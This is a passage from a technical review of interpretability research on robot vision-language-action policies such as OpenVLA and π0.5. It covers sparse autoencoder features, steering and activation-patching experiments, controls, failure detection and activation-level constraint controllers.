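C is a constant that sets the scale. A feature that never ranks among the top k gets no training signal from the reconstruction error, so it would stay useless. Swann and colleagues count a feature as dead after it has been inactive for 500 training steps. The highest-scoring dead features then produce ê, an estimate of the error e left by the active features, which can bring those dead features back into use.

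Other designs enforce sparsity differently. Jin and colleagues keep the highest scores across a batch, so a complicated activation can use more features than a simple one. Ahmed and colleagues penalize total feature activity instead of fixing k, and adjust the weight of the penalty. For OpenVLA, they adjust it until about 50 features are active at a time.

### Choices that shape the dictionary

The three teams studied some of the same policies with quite different settings.

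| | Swann and colleagues | Jin and colleagues | Ahmed and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input to the SAE | Average of all tokens | Single tokens | Single tokens |
| Features, π0.5 backbone | 2,048 | 2,048 | 8,192 |
| Features, OpenVLA | 2,048 | 32,768 | 16,384 |
| OpenVLA layers | 0, 8, 16, 24, 31 | 0, 16, 24, 31 | 20 |
| Episodes | Training recordings | The policy's own runs | The policy's own runs |

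Averaging the tokens gives one activation per timestep, which matches the robot's cycle of observing and acting. It also saves space, since storing every token of one layer for 2,000 episodes would have taken Swann and colleagues about 3.5 terabytes. But averaging dilutes information that only a few tokens carry, and Jin and colleagues cite work in which single-token processing was essential for preserving a policy's actions.

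A larger dictionary can separate more quantities, but it may also contain more dead features. At layer 16 of OpenVLA, only about 1,000 of Jin and colleagues' 32,768 features (3.1%) were ever active. If k is too small, the autoencoder leaves out quantities. In the toy example, k = 1 would lose the bowl and raise the squared error to 1.01, a fifth of the activation's squared length. If k is too large, the autoencoder can build an activation from many pieces that mean little on their own.

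The choice of layer also matters. Features in the first layer of π0.5's backbone look much like features of its input embeddings. The last layer's final output never reaches the action expert, which reads only intermediate results from inside the backbone's layers. When Swann and colleagues steered that output, the arm's movement didn't change.

The choice of episodes limits which features an autoencoder can learn. One fitted only to successful demonstrations is unlikely to learn a feature for a missed grasp.

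### Accurate reconstructions that stop the robot

A low reconstruction error doesn't guarantee that the dictionary contains what the policy needs. To test this, Jin and colleagues ran each policy in closed loop while replacing the activations at one layer with their reconstructions. At OpenVLA's layer 16, the reconstructions explained 99.9% of the variance, yet success on LIBERO fell from 68% to zero. At layer 31, they explained slightly less of the variance, 99.5%, but success was 35%.

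If a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction misses 0.1% of the variance, the error is about 3% as large as the activations' typical variation, since √0.001 ≈ 0.03. An error that size can change the action if the activations for two actions differ by equally little. OpenVLA chooses each number in an action from 256 bins, and Jin and colleagues argue that small errors shift the chosen bin and add up over time. Failed runs typically ended with near-zero actions. The arm stopped, so the image stayed the same and the policy kept outputting near-zero actions.

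With π0.5, success stayed above 95% at every layer tested. This is weaker evidence of good reconstruction in the late backbone layers, because almost nothing downstream depends on them. Deleting 16 random active features at layer 16 barely affected success, so even a poor reconstruction might pass there. At layer 0, the same deletion cut success on one group of tasks from 98% to 8%, so passing there is much stronger evidence.

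Reconstruction can also lose information without stopping the robot from working. Jin and colleagues averaged OpenVLA's activations over each run and trained a classifier to predict whether the run succeeded. On one group of tasks, its balanced accuracy was 98% with the original activations and 79% with the SAE features.

### General and memorised features

Swann and colleagues wanted to know whether a policy's features describe general skills or particular training episodes. They studied OpenVLA and two versions of π0.5, one fine-tuned on LIBERO and the other on DROID, a large collection of real robot recordings. For π0.5, they used layers 0, 5, 11 and 17 of both the backbone (k = 100) and the action expert (k = 64).

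They summarised each feature's activity with four measures. Episode coverage is the share of episodes in which feature j is active at least once:

c_j = |E_j⁺| / |E|

Onset count is the number of times the feature switches on in an episode. A variable s changes to 1 when the activation rises above 0.1 and returns to 0 only when the activation is exactly zero, so that small fluctuations don't count as new onsets:

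o_j = Σₜ max(0, sₜ − sₜ₋₁)

For example, the activations 0, 0.3, 0.05, 0, 0.2 and 0 contain two onsets. The researchers averaged this count over the episodes in which the feature was active. The other two measures are the average peak activation and the relative run length, which is the fraction of the episode that the feature stays on.

They labelled 30 features by hand, half of them general and half memorised, and fitted a logistic classifier to the four measures. For LIBERO the result was

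P(general) = σ(−4.20 + 1.89·onsets + 1.80·coverage + 0.52·peak − 0.36·run length)

where σ converts the sum into a probability. For DROID, the constant was −1.78 and the four weights were 0.74, 2.36, 0.35 and −1.04. The classifiers were 100% and 96.7% accurate when tested on each labelled feature in turn, but with only 30 examples this says little about thousands of other features.

| Model and data | Features classified | General | Memorised |
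|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, LIBERO-Goal, five layers | 9,389 | 42 | 99.6% |
| π0.5, LIBERO, four backbone layers | 7,175 | 188 | 97.4% |
| π0.5, DROID, four backbone layers | 6,649 | 719 | 89.2% |

Swann and colleagues conclude that larger and more varied training data produces more general features. That would fit the LIBERO-PRO tests, in which LIBERO-trained policies collapse in altered scenes. But Swann and colleagues used different classifiers for LIBERO and DROID, which could explain part of the difference in generality. If a feature switches on once, briefly, in every episode, the LIBERO classifier gives it a 38% chance of being general and the DROID classifier gives it 79%, ignoring the small terms for peak and run length. Applying both classifiers to both models would show how much of the difference remains when the classifier is the same.

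The classifiers also mislabel some plainly general features as memorised. One LIBERO feature marks the robot's starting pose and appears in 73% of episodes, but it counts as memorised because it switches on only once per episode. A DROID feature for grasping lids was active in 116 of the 135 episodes whose instructions mention a lid, but it counts as memorised because lids are rare in the dataset. Swann and colleagues acknowledge that they probably underestimate the number of general features.

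Another problem with the OpenVLA result is that the paper's appendix names a version of the model fine-tuned on LIBERO-Spatial, but the activations come from LIBERO-Goal. If the appendix is correct, the model was not fine-tuned on the LIBERO-Goal episodes, so the features can't be memories of them.

Swann and colleagues also tested knowledge insulation, a training method that protects the backbone from being overwritten while the action expert learns. With ordinary fine-tuning, the median probability that a feature was general fell from 0.190 after 10,000 steps to 0.181 after 90,000. It was 0.206 with knowledge insulation. They call these shifts subtle, and the differences are too small to show that the method makes a policy more general.

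### What the general features do

Memorised features can still be interpretable, meaning that a person can see what activates them. By this standard, Swann and colleagues judged 95 of 120 randomly chosen features interpretable.

The clearest general features follow the phases of a task. In LIBERO, feature 1129 activates when the robot grasps an object and again when it places it, so it activates twice in tasks with one object and four times in tasks with two. Feature 1902 is active while the robot carries the object and grows stronger as the goal gets closer. Feature 128 activates when the gripper is above an object it is about to grasp. In DROID, feature 586 responds to pinching thin objects such as plate edges, and about half as strongly to wider grasps.

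To test whether the policy uses these features, Swann and colleagues steered with them while π0.5 controlled a simulated arm. They added a multiple of the feature's decoder column to every token from the tenth timestep until the end. With feature 128, the arm moved to the target object and hovered over it without picking it up. With feature 1902, it skipped the grasp and went straight to the goal, in one case pushing the basket out of the way.

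Both results fit the features' names, but Swann and colleagues tried each feature on only three tasks and didn't report how often the behaviour occurred. They also found that many features with equally clear meanings had weak or unpredictable effects.

### Testing names on new episodes

Someone who names a feature from its strongest activations may be describing a coincidence in those examples. Ahmed and colleagues replaced this judgement with a fixed rule. They listed concepts in advance, such as "bowl grasped" or "gripper closes next", and used simulator data to mark when each was true. A feature got a concept's name only if the concept was true during at least 90% of the feature's activations (precision) and the feature was active during at least 5% of the concept's occurrences (recall). The name then had to pass the same thresholds on episodes not used to choose it.

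On four LIBERO tasks, the names given to features in π0.5 remained valid for 42 to 53 concepts per task, compared with 13 to 16 for single activation numbers and 8 to 11 for random directions. With OpenVLA, Ahmed and colleagues tested the names on new starting positions and on a task they had left out. Some feature names remained valid, but none did for individual neurons, single activation numbers or random directions.

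Ahmed and colleagues present their count of concepts with at least one reliable feature as evidence against Swann and colleagues' finding that most features are memorised, but this count doesn't measure what share of the thousands of features is general. A dictionary could be 99% memorised and still contain reliable features for dozens of concepts. The recall threshold is also only 5%, so a very narrow feature could pass, such as one that detects the gripper closing in only one part of the table.

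They also held named features at a high value in closed loop. In OpenVLA, this worked for 12 of 14 features named for a direction of arm movement, raising the share of steps in the named direction from at most 25% to at least 92%. Other features and random directions had little effect. In π0.5, the arm moved along the right axis but in the wrong direction. Holding a feature named for +x movement at a high value reduced the share of +x steps from 36% to 6%. Ahmed and colleagues found the same reversal with directions from supervised probes, so it isn't specific to autoencoders. A feature can therefore predict a movement correctly and still move the robot the opposite way when held at a high value.

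### Ranking features by robot events

Jin and colleagues chose which features to test without naming them. They first found the key moments in each run by choosing the fewest points on the gripper's path that reproduce it when joined by straight lines. Within each task, they then grouped similar moments, such as approaches or releases, using the camera images, the robot's state and the time elapsed. They kept a group only if it appeared in at least half of the runs.

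Each feature's score depends on how its activity changes within five steps of such a moment. The method compares the activity with three shapes: a pulse, a step up and a step down. For example, in a window of three steps, the step-up shape is (−1, 1, 1). After subtracting its mean and scaling it to length one, it becomes about (−0.816, 0.408, 0.408). A feature that goes from 0 to 3 and stays there scores 0 × (−0.816) + 3 × 0.408 + 3 × 0.408 ≈ 2.4. A feature with constant activity scores zero, however high that activity is.

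The researchers then switched off the top-ranked features one at a time. In OpenVLA's layer 31, this reduced average success from 68% to 49%. Switching off features chosen for high average activity reduced it only to about 64%, and switching off random features had no clear effect. The timing of a feature's activity was therefore a better guide to its importance than the average strength of that activity.

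The method was less useful for π0.5. Switching off single features in the backbone barely changed success. In the action expert, switching off nearly any highly ranked feature stopped the robot from succeeding, whichever ranking had selected it. The features were not specific to one task either. In OpenVLA, switching off a feature chosen for one task lowered success by 18 points on that task and by 17 on a different one.

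Jin and colleagues also tested directions found without an SAE that disturbed the activations by the same amount. In the last layer of π0.5's action expert, weakening a selected SAE feature reduced success from 99% to 77%. A direction from principal component analysis, a much simpler method, reduced it to 79.5%, and a random direction reduced it to 89%. Much of the effect therefore came from disturbing this layer in any direction, and the SAE's advantage over principal component analysis was within the margin of error.

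### Untrained networks and different seeds

One objection from research on language models applies to all of this work. A feature can look meaningful without reflecting anything the network learned. Heap and colleagues reported in 2025 that sparse autoencoders find interpretable-looking features even in networks with random weights. This is possible because the input has structure of its own. If a bowl is in view in some frames and not in others, even a random network will produce different activations for the two kinds of frame.

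The appropriate control is to fit an autoencoder to an untrained copy of the same network and apply the same test of meaning. Ahmed and colleagues did this for OpenVLA, and none of the untrained copy's features had a name that passed the test. Swann and colleagues compared π0.5 with SigLIP, an image encoder that had never seen robot data, and found that SigLIP's features lacked the clear link to robot events. This suggests robot training matters, but SigLIP is a trained network, so the comparison doesn't answer Heap and colleagues' objection. Without a random-weight control, we don't know how many of the 95 features would have looked just as interpretable in an untrained policy.

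Paulo and Belrose raised the other objection, also in 2025. They found that autoencoders trained on the same data learn different features when started from different random seeds. A feature may therefore reflect an arbitrary choice by the autoencoder rather than a unit that the policy uses. Researchers can test this by training several autoencoders and matching features whose directions are similar.

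Evidence is mixed on whether separately trained autoencoders find the same features in robot models. Swann and colleagues trained seven autoencoders and found that the main features in one example episode recurred, with similar timing. In Ahmed and colleagues' work on OpenVLA, two autoencoders shared 81–83% of their named features. But when Jin and colleagues compared the five top-ranked features from different seeds, at most two matched.

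These figures are not directly comparable, because a feature that passes a strict naming test is probably more stable than one that merely ranks in the top five. The type of autoencoder may also matter. Jin and colleagues' broader conclusion did hold, since switching off the top features in π0.5's action expert lowered success by 67 to 89 points with each of three autoencoders. It is therefore safer to claim that a layer contains information about grasping than to claim that feature 1129 is the policy's grasping unit.

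### Detecting and explaining failures

Ahmed and colleagues used their named features to detect when a robot was about to fail. At each step, they recorded whether each feature was active, how often it had been active over the last 4, 16 and 64 frames, and how often it had switched on or off. A linear model combined these numbers into a failure score and raised an alarm when the score stayed above a threshold for three frames.

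Because the model is linear, the score splits exactly into contributions from each feature:

s − s̄ = Σⱼ wⱼ(zⱼ − z̄ⱼ)

Here zⱼ is one of the recorded numbers, z̄ⱼ is its average in successful runs, and wⱼ is its weight. Suppose the feature for closing the gripper is active, the feature for being near the bowl is inactive, and these two contribute most to the alarm. Then the policy is probably closing the gripper too early.

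The researchers compared this detector with one that used the full activations. They measured AUROC, the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen failed run a higher score than a randomly chosen successful one, where 0.5 is chance. For π0.5 in simulation, the AUROC was 0.991 with the named features and 0.988 with the full activations, and using the named features cut false alarms from 6% to 3% of successful runs. For OpenVLA, the two detectors performed about equally well, with AUROCs between 0.89 and 1.00. On a physical robot, their AUROCs were only 0.60 to 0.74, and the margins of error included 0.5. That test had just 41 attempts, and operators stopped the robot soon after something went wrong, so few frames showed the failure.

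The explanations were much less accurate than the alarms. A language model wrote a short diagnosis from the feature record and identified the correct type of failure in 15 of 48 OpenVLA cases and about a third of π0.5 cases. A simple rule applied to the same record did about as well. Ahmed and colleagues attribute the errors to missing concepts, since the record can't distinguish failures in phases it doesn't cover. An operator could reasonably use such a system as an alarm, but its diagnoses are too often wrong to rely on.

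### Policies that also predict the future

World-action models are robot policies that learn to predict future observations as well as actions. In *Beyond Task Success*, Mai, Zhu and Do (2026) trained autoencoders on four of these models and three ordinary VLAs to compare them. They used a classifier to sort the features into memorised ones, "reactive" ones that describe the present, and "predictive" ones that carry information about later states or actions. The classifier used Swann and colleagues' four measures and three new ones, including how closely a feature's direction matches later activations.

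The table gives the percentage of active features that the classifier labelled predictive. Only world-action models have a separate set of activations for the imagined future.

| Policy | Use of prediction | Current image | Future | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LingBot-VA | Imagines, then acts | 17.0 | 53.2 | 4.3 |
| Cosmos Policy | Predicts both together | 2.7 | 5.9 | 2.0 |
| VLA-JEPA | During training only | 13.2 | 16.9 | 59.8 |
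| FastWAM | During training only | 4.0 | 7.3 | 2.0 |
| π0.5 | None | 1.2 | – | 0.8 |
| π0 | None | 0.8 | – | 0.5 |
| X-VLA | None | 0.3 | – | 0.9 |

The difference between the two groups is consistent, but the percentages can mislead. VLA-JEPA's 59.8% means that about 55 of only 92 active features were predictive, because 91% of its dictionary was dead. The measure also favours models with a future stream, since features fitted to imagined future states will resemble future states. A feature that encodes the present can also score well if the scene hardly changes.

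LingBot-VA also moved target objects towards their goals more steadily than the VLAs did. Mai and colleagues suggest that predictive features help explain such advantages, but they call the evidence associative. They did not remove the features to see whether the advantages disappeared.

Their results also show how much the share of features classified as memorised depends on the method. They classified 64% of the features for π0.5's current image as memorised, while Swann and colleagues classified 97% for its backbone on LIBERO. The two studies used different layers, labels and classifiers, so neither number should be taken as a property of π0.5 itself.

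### Building sparsity into a world model

Researchers can train a model to use sparse codes from the start, instead of breaking down its activations after training. *LpWM* (Kuang, Dagade and colleagues, 2026) does this with a world model based on LeWorldModel. LeWorldModel's encodings use nearly all their numbers for every frame. *LpWM* changes the training objective so that many of the numbers are exactly zero and the rest are positive.

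Their reason is that sparse codes can make motion simpler to predict. For example, we can divide a square floor with sides of length 1 into 10 by 10 cells and represent a robot's position with 100 numbers, where the occupied cell is 1 and all others are 0. For a given action, a table that lists where each cell leads is enough to predict the next position. This table is a matrix, so the prediction is linear even if the robot's real motion is not. The code loses some accuracy because it places the robot at the centre of its cell, which can be up to 0.07 from its true position. Halving this error takes four times as many cells, or 64 times as many in a system with six dimensions.

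Kuang and colleagues therefore used codes with several active numbers. In the block-pushing task Push-T, their model's planning success rate was 11 to 57 percentage points higher than LeWorldModel's when both used medium-sized predictors. With large predictors the two models did about equally well, and with the simplest linear predictor both failed. So sparsity reduced the need for a large predictor but didn't improve the best results.

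The codes were also partly interpretable. In an environment where the rules of motion differed between zones, the set of active numbers identified the zone as well as the full code did, while the values of those numbers were better for reading the exact position. In a task with a robot arm and a cube, changes in the active set at first correlated with the arm's movement (0.87). After the researchers added a training term that kept the active set stable over time, the changes correlated instead with the cube's movement (0.80) and contact with the gripper (0.61).

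### Looking for mass and velocity

Most of the features these five papers describe concern grasping, task phases, objects or the robot arm's movement. None has been shown to track an object's mass or velocity. The closest result, for the cube, concerns how quickly the active set changes, not a feature whose value represents speed. Any code that depends on the cube's position will tend to change faster when the cube moves faster.

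The experiments were not designed to find mass. Ahmed and colleagues' list of concepts for LIBERO covers contact, grasping, lifting and motion, but not weight. Jin and colleagues define events by the gripper's path, so a heavy object and a light one would look the same if the gripper moved them the same way. If every soup can in a dataset weighs the same, a feature for soup cans also predicts their mass perfectly. The wooden cubes raised the same problem, and an autoencoder does not solve it.

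Velocity is also difficult because it can be positive or negative, while SAE feature activations can't be negative. One feature therefore can't represent both leftward and rightward motion, so an autoencoder would need at least two. It might also use separate features for slow, medium and fast motion. Someone looking for a single feature that rises steadily with speed could then miss velocity even when it can easily be recovered with a linear probe.

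A scene like PokeWorld, where mass varies independently of appearance, would allow a proper search for mass features. The researcher would train the autoencoder without labels, look for features that track mass after a push but not before it, and test them on new episodes. An untrained copy of the model and several random seeds would serve as controls, and a linear probe on the same activations would show whether the autoencoder had missed information about mass.

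## Testing features by intervening on a running robot policy

Researchers named most of the features in the previous section by looking at when they were active. To test whether a policy uses a feature as its name suggests, they change the activation while the policy runs and watch what the robot does. They make the change along a direction that can come from a probe, an autoencoder or the network's own weights.

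### Adding, removing and inserting

Let h be the activation at one layer and token, and v a direction of length one. The simplest intervention adds a multiple of the direction:

h′ = h + αv

With h = (2, 1), v = (0.6, 0.8) and α = 1, the new activation is (2.6, 1.8). If the robot's behaviour changes as predicted, something after this layer responds to v. The policy may still not use v in normal operation, because α may have produced a value that never occurs there. If the behaviour doesn't change, later layers may ignore v, α may have been too small, or the network may hold other copies of the same quantity, as V-JEPA 2 does for direction of motion.

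Removing a direction by projection subtracts whatever part of h lies along it:

h′ = h − (v·h)v

In the example v·h = 2, so the result is (0.8, −0.6), which has no component along v. If the robot then loses one specific ability, the policy probably depended on the information v carried. If the robot fails altogether, the change may have done general damage. If the robot's behavior doesn't change, either the policy doesn't use v or it has the same information elsewhere. Zero can also be far outside the usual range of v·h. If v·h normally lies between 4 and 6, setting it to its average of 5 removes the information with less disturbance.

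Inserting an activation from another run is activation patching, either of the whole activation or only of its part along v:

h′ = h_source, or h′ = h + (v·h_source − v·h)v

If the robot starts to behave as it did in the source run, the inserted part carries enough information to produce that behaviour. Inserting a whole activation doesn't show which of its thousands of numbers mattered. If nothing changes, the difference between the two runs may pass through other tokens or layers. The insertion may also have failed for a technical reason, which a researcher can check for by seeing whether the next layer's activations changed at all.

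### What the closed loop changes

When someone steers a language model, its input changes only by the words it writes, but a robot's input changes with every movement. Suppose adding v shifts each command 1 mm to the left for ten steps. The gripper is now 1 cm off, so it catches a bowl by the rim and drops it, and the robot spends the rest of the episode trying to pick it up. Someone who compared only the outcomes might mistake v for a grasping feature. Most other features would also activate differently from then on, just because the camera sees a different scene.

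Feedback can also hide an effect. If the policy detects that the gripper is left of the bowl and corrects for it, the path hardly changes, even though v altered every command.

Jeong, Choi and colleagues (2026) formalize this coupling in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis for Vision-Language-Action Models*. In their definition, a direction steers a physical quantity, such as an object's height, if the quantity's expected value after the robot's next sequence of actions never falls as α grows. The direction can depend on the current state, because the same change in action can have different effects in different states. For example, moving the gripper 5 cm forward pushes a box it already touches but has no effect on a box 10 cm away.

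They also prove that, under certain smoothness conditions, a representation exists from which a linear readout can predict such future values to any desired accuracy, given the planned actions. The proof shows only that such a representation exists, so a trained policy may not contain one. The theory also assumes that no new observations arrive while a sequence of actions runs, so it covers one turn of the loop but not the whole episode.

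A practical way to separate direct from indirect effects is to feed the steered and unsteered policies the same recorded observations and compare their commands. A closed-loop run then shows the results of those commands.

### Controls

Intervening with random directions of the same length as the direction under test shows how much any change of that size affects behaviour. This control matters because policies can be fragile, and in Jin and colleagues' tests a random direction was enough to lower π0.5's success rate. The control should use more than one random direction, applied at the same layers as the direction under test.

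Reversing the sign of v should reverse its effect. If both +v and −v make the arm slower, v probably disrupts movement in general. Trying several values of α gives a dose-response curve. If the effect grows gradually with α, that suggests later layers use v as a quantity. No effect at low values followed by a sudden collapse in behavior suggests that the intervention is damaging the policy.

Two runs can differ even without an intervention, because simulators vary the starting positions of objects and π0.5 starts each action sequence from random numbers. Using the same random seeds with and without the intervention removes these differences, at least until the two runs diverge. Researchers should also report task success beside the intended effect, because an intervention meant to slow the arm would appear to work if the arm had stopped moving.

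### "Fast" and "slow" neurons

Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, found directions without any robot data. In each transformer layer, the part that processes tokens separately computes a set of numbers fᵢ from its input x and outputs

Σᵢ fᵢ(x) wᵢ

The vectors wᵢ, called value vectors, are fixed after training. Each has as many entries as the network's final activation, so multiplying it by the output matrix gives a score for every token in the vocabulary. For one vector in π0-FAST, a version of π0 that outputs actions as tokens, the highest-scoring tokens are "fast", "FAST" and "quickly".

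To check whether robot training erases such meanings, the researchers sampled ten vectors per layer from π0 and from the vision-language model it started from. They counted a vector as having a pattern if at least 4 of its 30 top tokens had something in common. The share of vectors with a pattern was similar before and after robot training. The researchers acknowledge this doesn't show that the meanings affect the robot.

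The researchers steered the policy by choosing a cluster of vectors with related top tokens and setting each fᵢ in it to the same constant. With OpenVLA in simulation, they compared hand-picked "fast" and "slow" clusters of 10 or 20 vectors at six strengths, over ten long LIBERO tasks with ten runs each. The gripper moved 27.7% further on average with the fast clusters, and 148.5% further in the most extreme configuration. All ten matched comparisons were statistically significant. The effect sizes, measured as the difference in means divided by the spread, ranged from −0.09 (absent or slightly reversed) to 1.42 (large).

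These figures compare the fast and slow interventions with each other, so they don't show which of the two changed the robot's behaviour. Häon and colleagues also don't report how often the tasks succeeded, so a gripper that covered more distance may have wandered off.

Another experiment in simulation compared the effects of steering at different layers of the network. Steering an "up" cluster in the late layers moved the gripper by 0.086 on average, compared with 0.007 for a cluster in the early layers and 0.098 for one drawn from all layers. The researchers measured this movement along the y axis, but other work with the same simulator treats z as vertical, so the movement was sideways unless they used a different convention.

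Häon and colleagues ran the physical tests with π0-FAST on a UR5 arm. They fine-tuned the model on 75 episodes of carrying a toy penguin at three heights and 120 episodes of carrying a toy seal at three speeds. The instructions never mentioned height or speed. They then steered the model with six vectors per concept and ran each condition ten times. The "low" cluster produced the lowest paths and the "slow" cluster the smallest movements, and both had more effect than adding the words to the prompt. The "high" and "fast" clusters made little difference. The researchers suggest that the model may already treat its normal movement as high and fast.

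In the speed test, the robot carried out only the unsteered actions while the computer recorded what the steered policy would have done. The steered and unsteered policies therefore received the same observations, so the test isolates the direct effect of steering, but it doesn't show that a steered robot would finish the task slowly.

Steering with six random vectors had little effect, which supports the choice of vectors, but the control was not well matched. If π0-FAST's vectors are numbered layer by layer, as OpenVLA's are, 21 of the 24 hand-picked vectors are in the last quarter of the network, compared with an expected one or two of the six random ones. Steering OpenVLA also worked best in the late layers. But the "high" and "fast" clusters would be entirely in that quarter too, and they had no clear effect, so location alone is unlikely to explain the results for "low" and "slow".

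### Velocity, a word or a motor command

A "fast" direction in these models almost certainly doesn't encode how fast something is moving, because their inputs contain no velocity. OpenVLA receives a single image, and π0-FAST here receives two images from the same moment plus the positions of the joints and gripper.

It could also encode a word. The researchers named the vectors from the vocabulary and searched for "safe" as well as "slow", so half of the vectors in the "slow" cluster have top tokens about safety. Two of the six "fast" vectors are about risk. If the slow cluster works, the relevant concept may be closer to caution than to speed.

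A vector could instead encode a motor command. One of the slow vectors has several action tokens among its top ten tokens, along with "slow" and "slowly", and one of the "up" vectors in OpenVLA has an action token in second place. Increasing either vector directly raises the scores of particular movements, so its effect doesn't require the model to use a concept such as "slow" or "up".

Because the model was fine-tuned to imitate slow, medium and fast demonstrations, steering may also have just selected one of these styles. Researchers could remove the vectors that score action tokens highly and see whether the rest still slow the arm. They could also record the slow neurons' ordinary activity and check whether it differs between the slow and fast demonstrations. So far, the experiments show that some vectors with names about slowness reduce the size of π0-FAST's commands, but they are not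 evidence that the model represents velocity.

### Playing one task's activations into another

In *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026) ran the largest set of interventions so far, with more than 394,000 simulated episodes on four benchmarks. They studied five VLAs (π0.5, OpenVLA-OFT, X-VLA, SmolVLA and GR00T N1.5) and ACT, a small policy without language input. OpenVLA-OFT is a version of OpenVLA that outputs continuous action values instead of choosing from discrete bins.

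To test whether these policies rely on vision or language, Grant and colleagues ran π0.5 with an empty prompt while inserting activations recorded with the correct prompt. The resulting actions had a cosine similarity of 0.999 to the normal ones, against 0.775 without the insertion. Inserting only the first layer's activations gave 0.997. They take this as evidence that vision dominates. But the recorded activations were computed from the correct prompt, so inserting them also restores the language information. If the insertion replaces every token's activations at the first layer, the later layers will almost necessarily repeat the original computation.

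Changing the prompt without inserting anything is a better test. The table gives success rates in percent.

| Policy | Task group | Correct prompt | Empty prompt | Wrong object named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | Object | 77.4 | 77.0 | 74.2 |
| π0.5 | Goal | 83.3 | 80.0 | 76.7 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | Object | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | Goal | 100 | 10 | 10 |
| X-VLA | Object | 100 | 60 | 60–90 |
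| X-VLA | Goal | 94 | 10 | 4–10 |
| GR00T N1.5 | Object | 93 | 70 | 50 |
| GR00T N1.5 | Goal | 97 | 0 | 0 |

In LIBERO's Goal tasks, several goals share one scene, so the image doesn't show which goal to pursue, and three of the four policies depend heavily on the prompt. Grant and colleagues had claimed that vision completely dominates language in a smaller, three-model version of the study presented at ICLR. The fuller results support a narrower claim, that policies neglect language when the scene already determines the task. Even the result for π0.5 is less clear than the table suggests, because elsewhere the paper lists the policy's success rate on the Goal tasks with an empty prompt as 0%.

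In the best-known experiment, Grant and colleagues inserted activations from one task while π0.5 attempted another. Success fell from 83.3% to 2.2%, though it was 35.0% when the two tasks shared a scene. On the Goal tasks, giving π0.5 the other task's prompt without inserting anything already lowered success from 91.5% to zero, so the drop there can't be attributed to the insertion. The Spatial tasks allow a cleaner comparison because π0.5 kept its own prompt. Inserting activations into its vision-language backbone lowered success from 100% to 20.6%, though over only 34 pairs.

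The robot's path is more informative than the failure. In 99.6% of the π0.5 pairs and 99.8% of the X-VLA pairs, the path resembled the source task more than the task in front of the robot. The figure was 77.9% for OpenVLA-OFT and 57.0% for GR00T. In SmolVLA, insertion into the action expert produced source-like behaviour in only 15.8% of pairs, and insertion into the vision-language part did so in 9.0%. Where the effect was strong, the arm reached for where the source task's object had been.

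Grant and colleagues claim that the policies store "spatially bound motor programs", which are sequences of movements tied to particular coordinates in the workspace, rather than abstract tasks such as "pick up the bowl" that apply wherever the bowl is.

However, a policy with a general rule would produce the same result. Suppose the policy reaches for a bowl wherever it detects one. If the inserted activations encode a bowl on the left, the arm will go left even though the real bowl is on the right. If the insertion replaces nearly everything at every step, the policy no longer responds to the scene and just replays the recording.

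One could distinguish the two by recording source episodes with the bowl in places absent from training. If the inserted behaviour still sent the robot to the familiar place, it would be tied to coordinates. For now, evidence from ordinary behaviour is more helpful. Grant and colleagues cite tests in which success fell from 97% to zero when objects were moved by 0.2 units.

A null result can come from a failed intervention, and the ACT result may be an example. Inserting activations from a different task left ACT's actions identical to the last bit. The paper infers that the encoder's representations are entirely specific to each task. But different activations would normally change the actions at least slightly, so it is more likely that the inserted activations never reached the output.

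### Pooled autoencoders and a corrected ablation

Grant and colleagues also tested whether a sparse autoencoder should process tokens separately or average them first. They replaced π0.5's activations with reconstructions in 2,500 episodes. The success rate was 74.5% without reconstruction, 69.9% with token-by-token reconstruction and 0.4% with averaging, although the averaged version explained 95–98% of the variance. π0.5's action expert handles 50 future actions as 50 tokens, and the averaged version applies the same correction to all of them, which removes differences between early and late movements. In X-VLA, however, averaging preserved behaviour slightly better than processing tokens separately.

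Token-by-token reconstruction also changed the policy's behavior in ways that the average success rate does not show. Success fell from 79% to 41% on one task and rose from 60% to 99% on another.

A correction in the paper's appendix shows how much an intervention's effect depends on where it is applied. Removing features linked to "put" had lowered success on the Goal tasks from 100% to 5% when the researchers applied the change to the whole residual stream. When they limited it to the output of the feedforward part, removing two to five features had no significant effect. Amplifying features still lowered success, by 14% at 7 times their natural strength and by about 51% at 15 times. Grant and colleagues interpret these results together as a sign of redundancy, meaning that the policy can do without one copy of a signal but a very strong copy disrupts it. The removed features may also have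 mattered little.

### Correcting only when a limit is broken

Adding the same vector at every step ignores what the policy is already doing. Buurmeijer, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026), in *Observing and Controlling Features in Vision-Language-Action Models*, add only as much as is needed. They average a layer's tokens into one vector x and fit a linear probe, which they call an observer:

ξ̂ = W·x + b

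If the estimate ξ̂ exceeds an upper limit ξ_max, they add the shortest vector that brings it back to the limit:

u = (ξ_max − ξ̂) W/‖W‖²

For example, suppose the observer estimates that the arm will lift an object 0.15 m, the limit is 0.10 m and W = (0.3, 0.4). Then ‖W‖² = 0.25 and u = −0.05 × (0.3, 0.4)/0.25 = (−0.06, −0.08). Adding u lowers the estimate by 0.05 m, to the limit. The same formula works for a lower limit, and u is zero when the estimate is within the limits. The controller adds u to every token, which is the smallest change that shifts their average by u.

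The formula guarantees that the estimate ends up within the limits, but not that the robot obeys them. The researchers tested the robot's behavior in closed loop.

Before that, they checked for a dose-response relationship. They pushed the activations of one layer at a time along W in π0 and π0-FAST and averaged the change in the commands over 50 LIBERO episodes. All six continuous parts of the command changed gradually with α, mostly in the expected order, but the gripper command was less regular. Pushes in later layers had less effect, perhaps because activations there are larger, so the same push is relatively smaller.

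The closed-loop experiments used π0.5. The table shows how often the robot did what the researchers wanted, over 100 simulated runs for the bottle and 50 physical runs for each of the others.

| Desired behaviour | Unsteered | Prompt | Value vectors | Observer and controller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grasp wine bottle at the base | 28% | 40% | 3% | 73% |
| Grasp coffee mug by the handle | 14% | 46% | 38% | 74% |
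| Choose banana, not fork, for a blender | 52% | 40% | 64% | 100% |
| Choose glass, not plastic, bowl for an oven | 48% | 62% | 94% | 100% |

The robot picked up the mug or chosen object with every method, so the gains don't come from broken behaviour. In another simulated test, the controller had to keep the lift below 0.10 m or above 0.20 m. It met each limit much more often than the unsteered policy and kept task success high. Häon and colleagues' value vectors met the upper limit in about 74% of runs and the lower limit in none, the same one-sided pattern as on the UR5. Clipping the commanded movements also worked well, so limiting height doesn't require steering activations. Steering is more useful for choices such as whether to grasp the handle or the rim, which no single command expresses.

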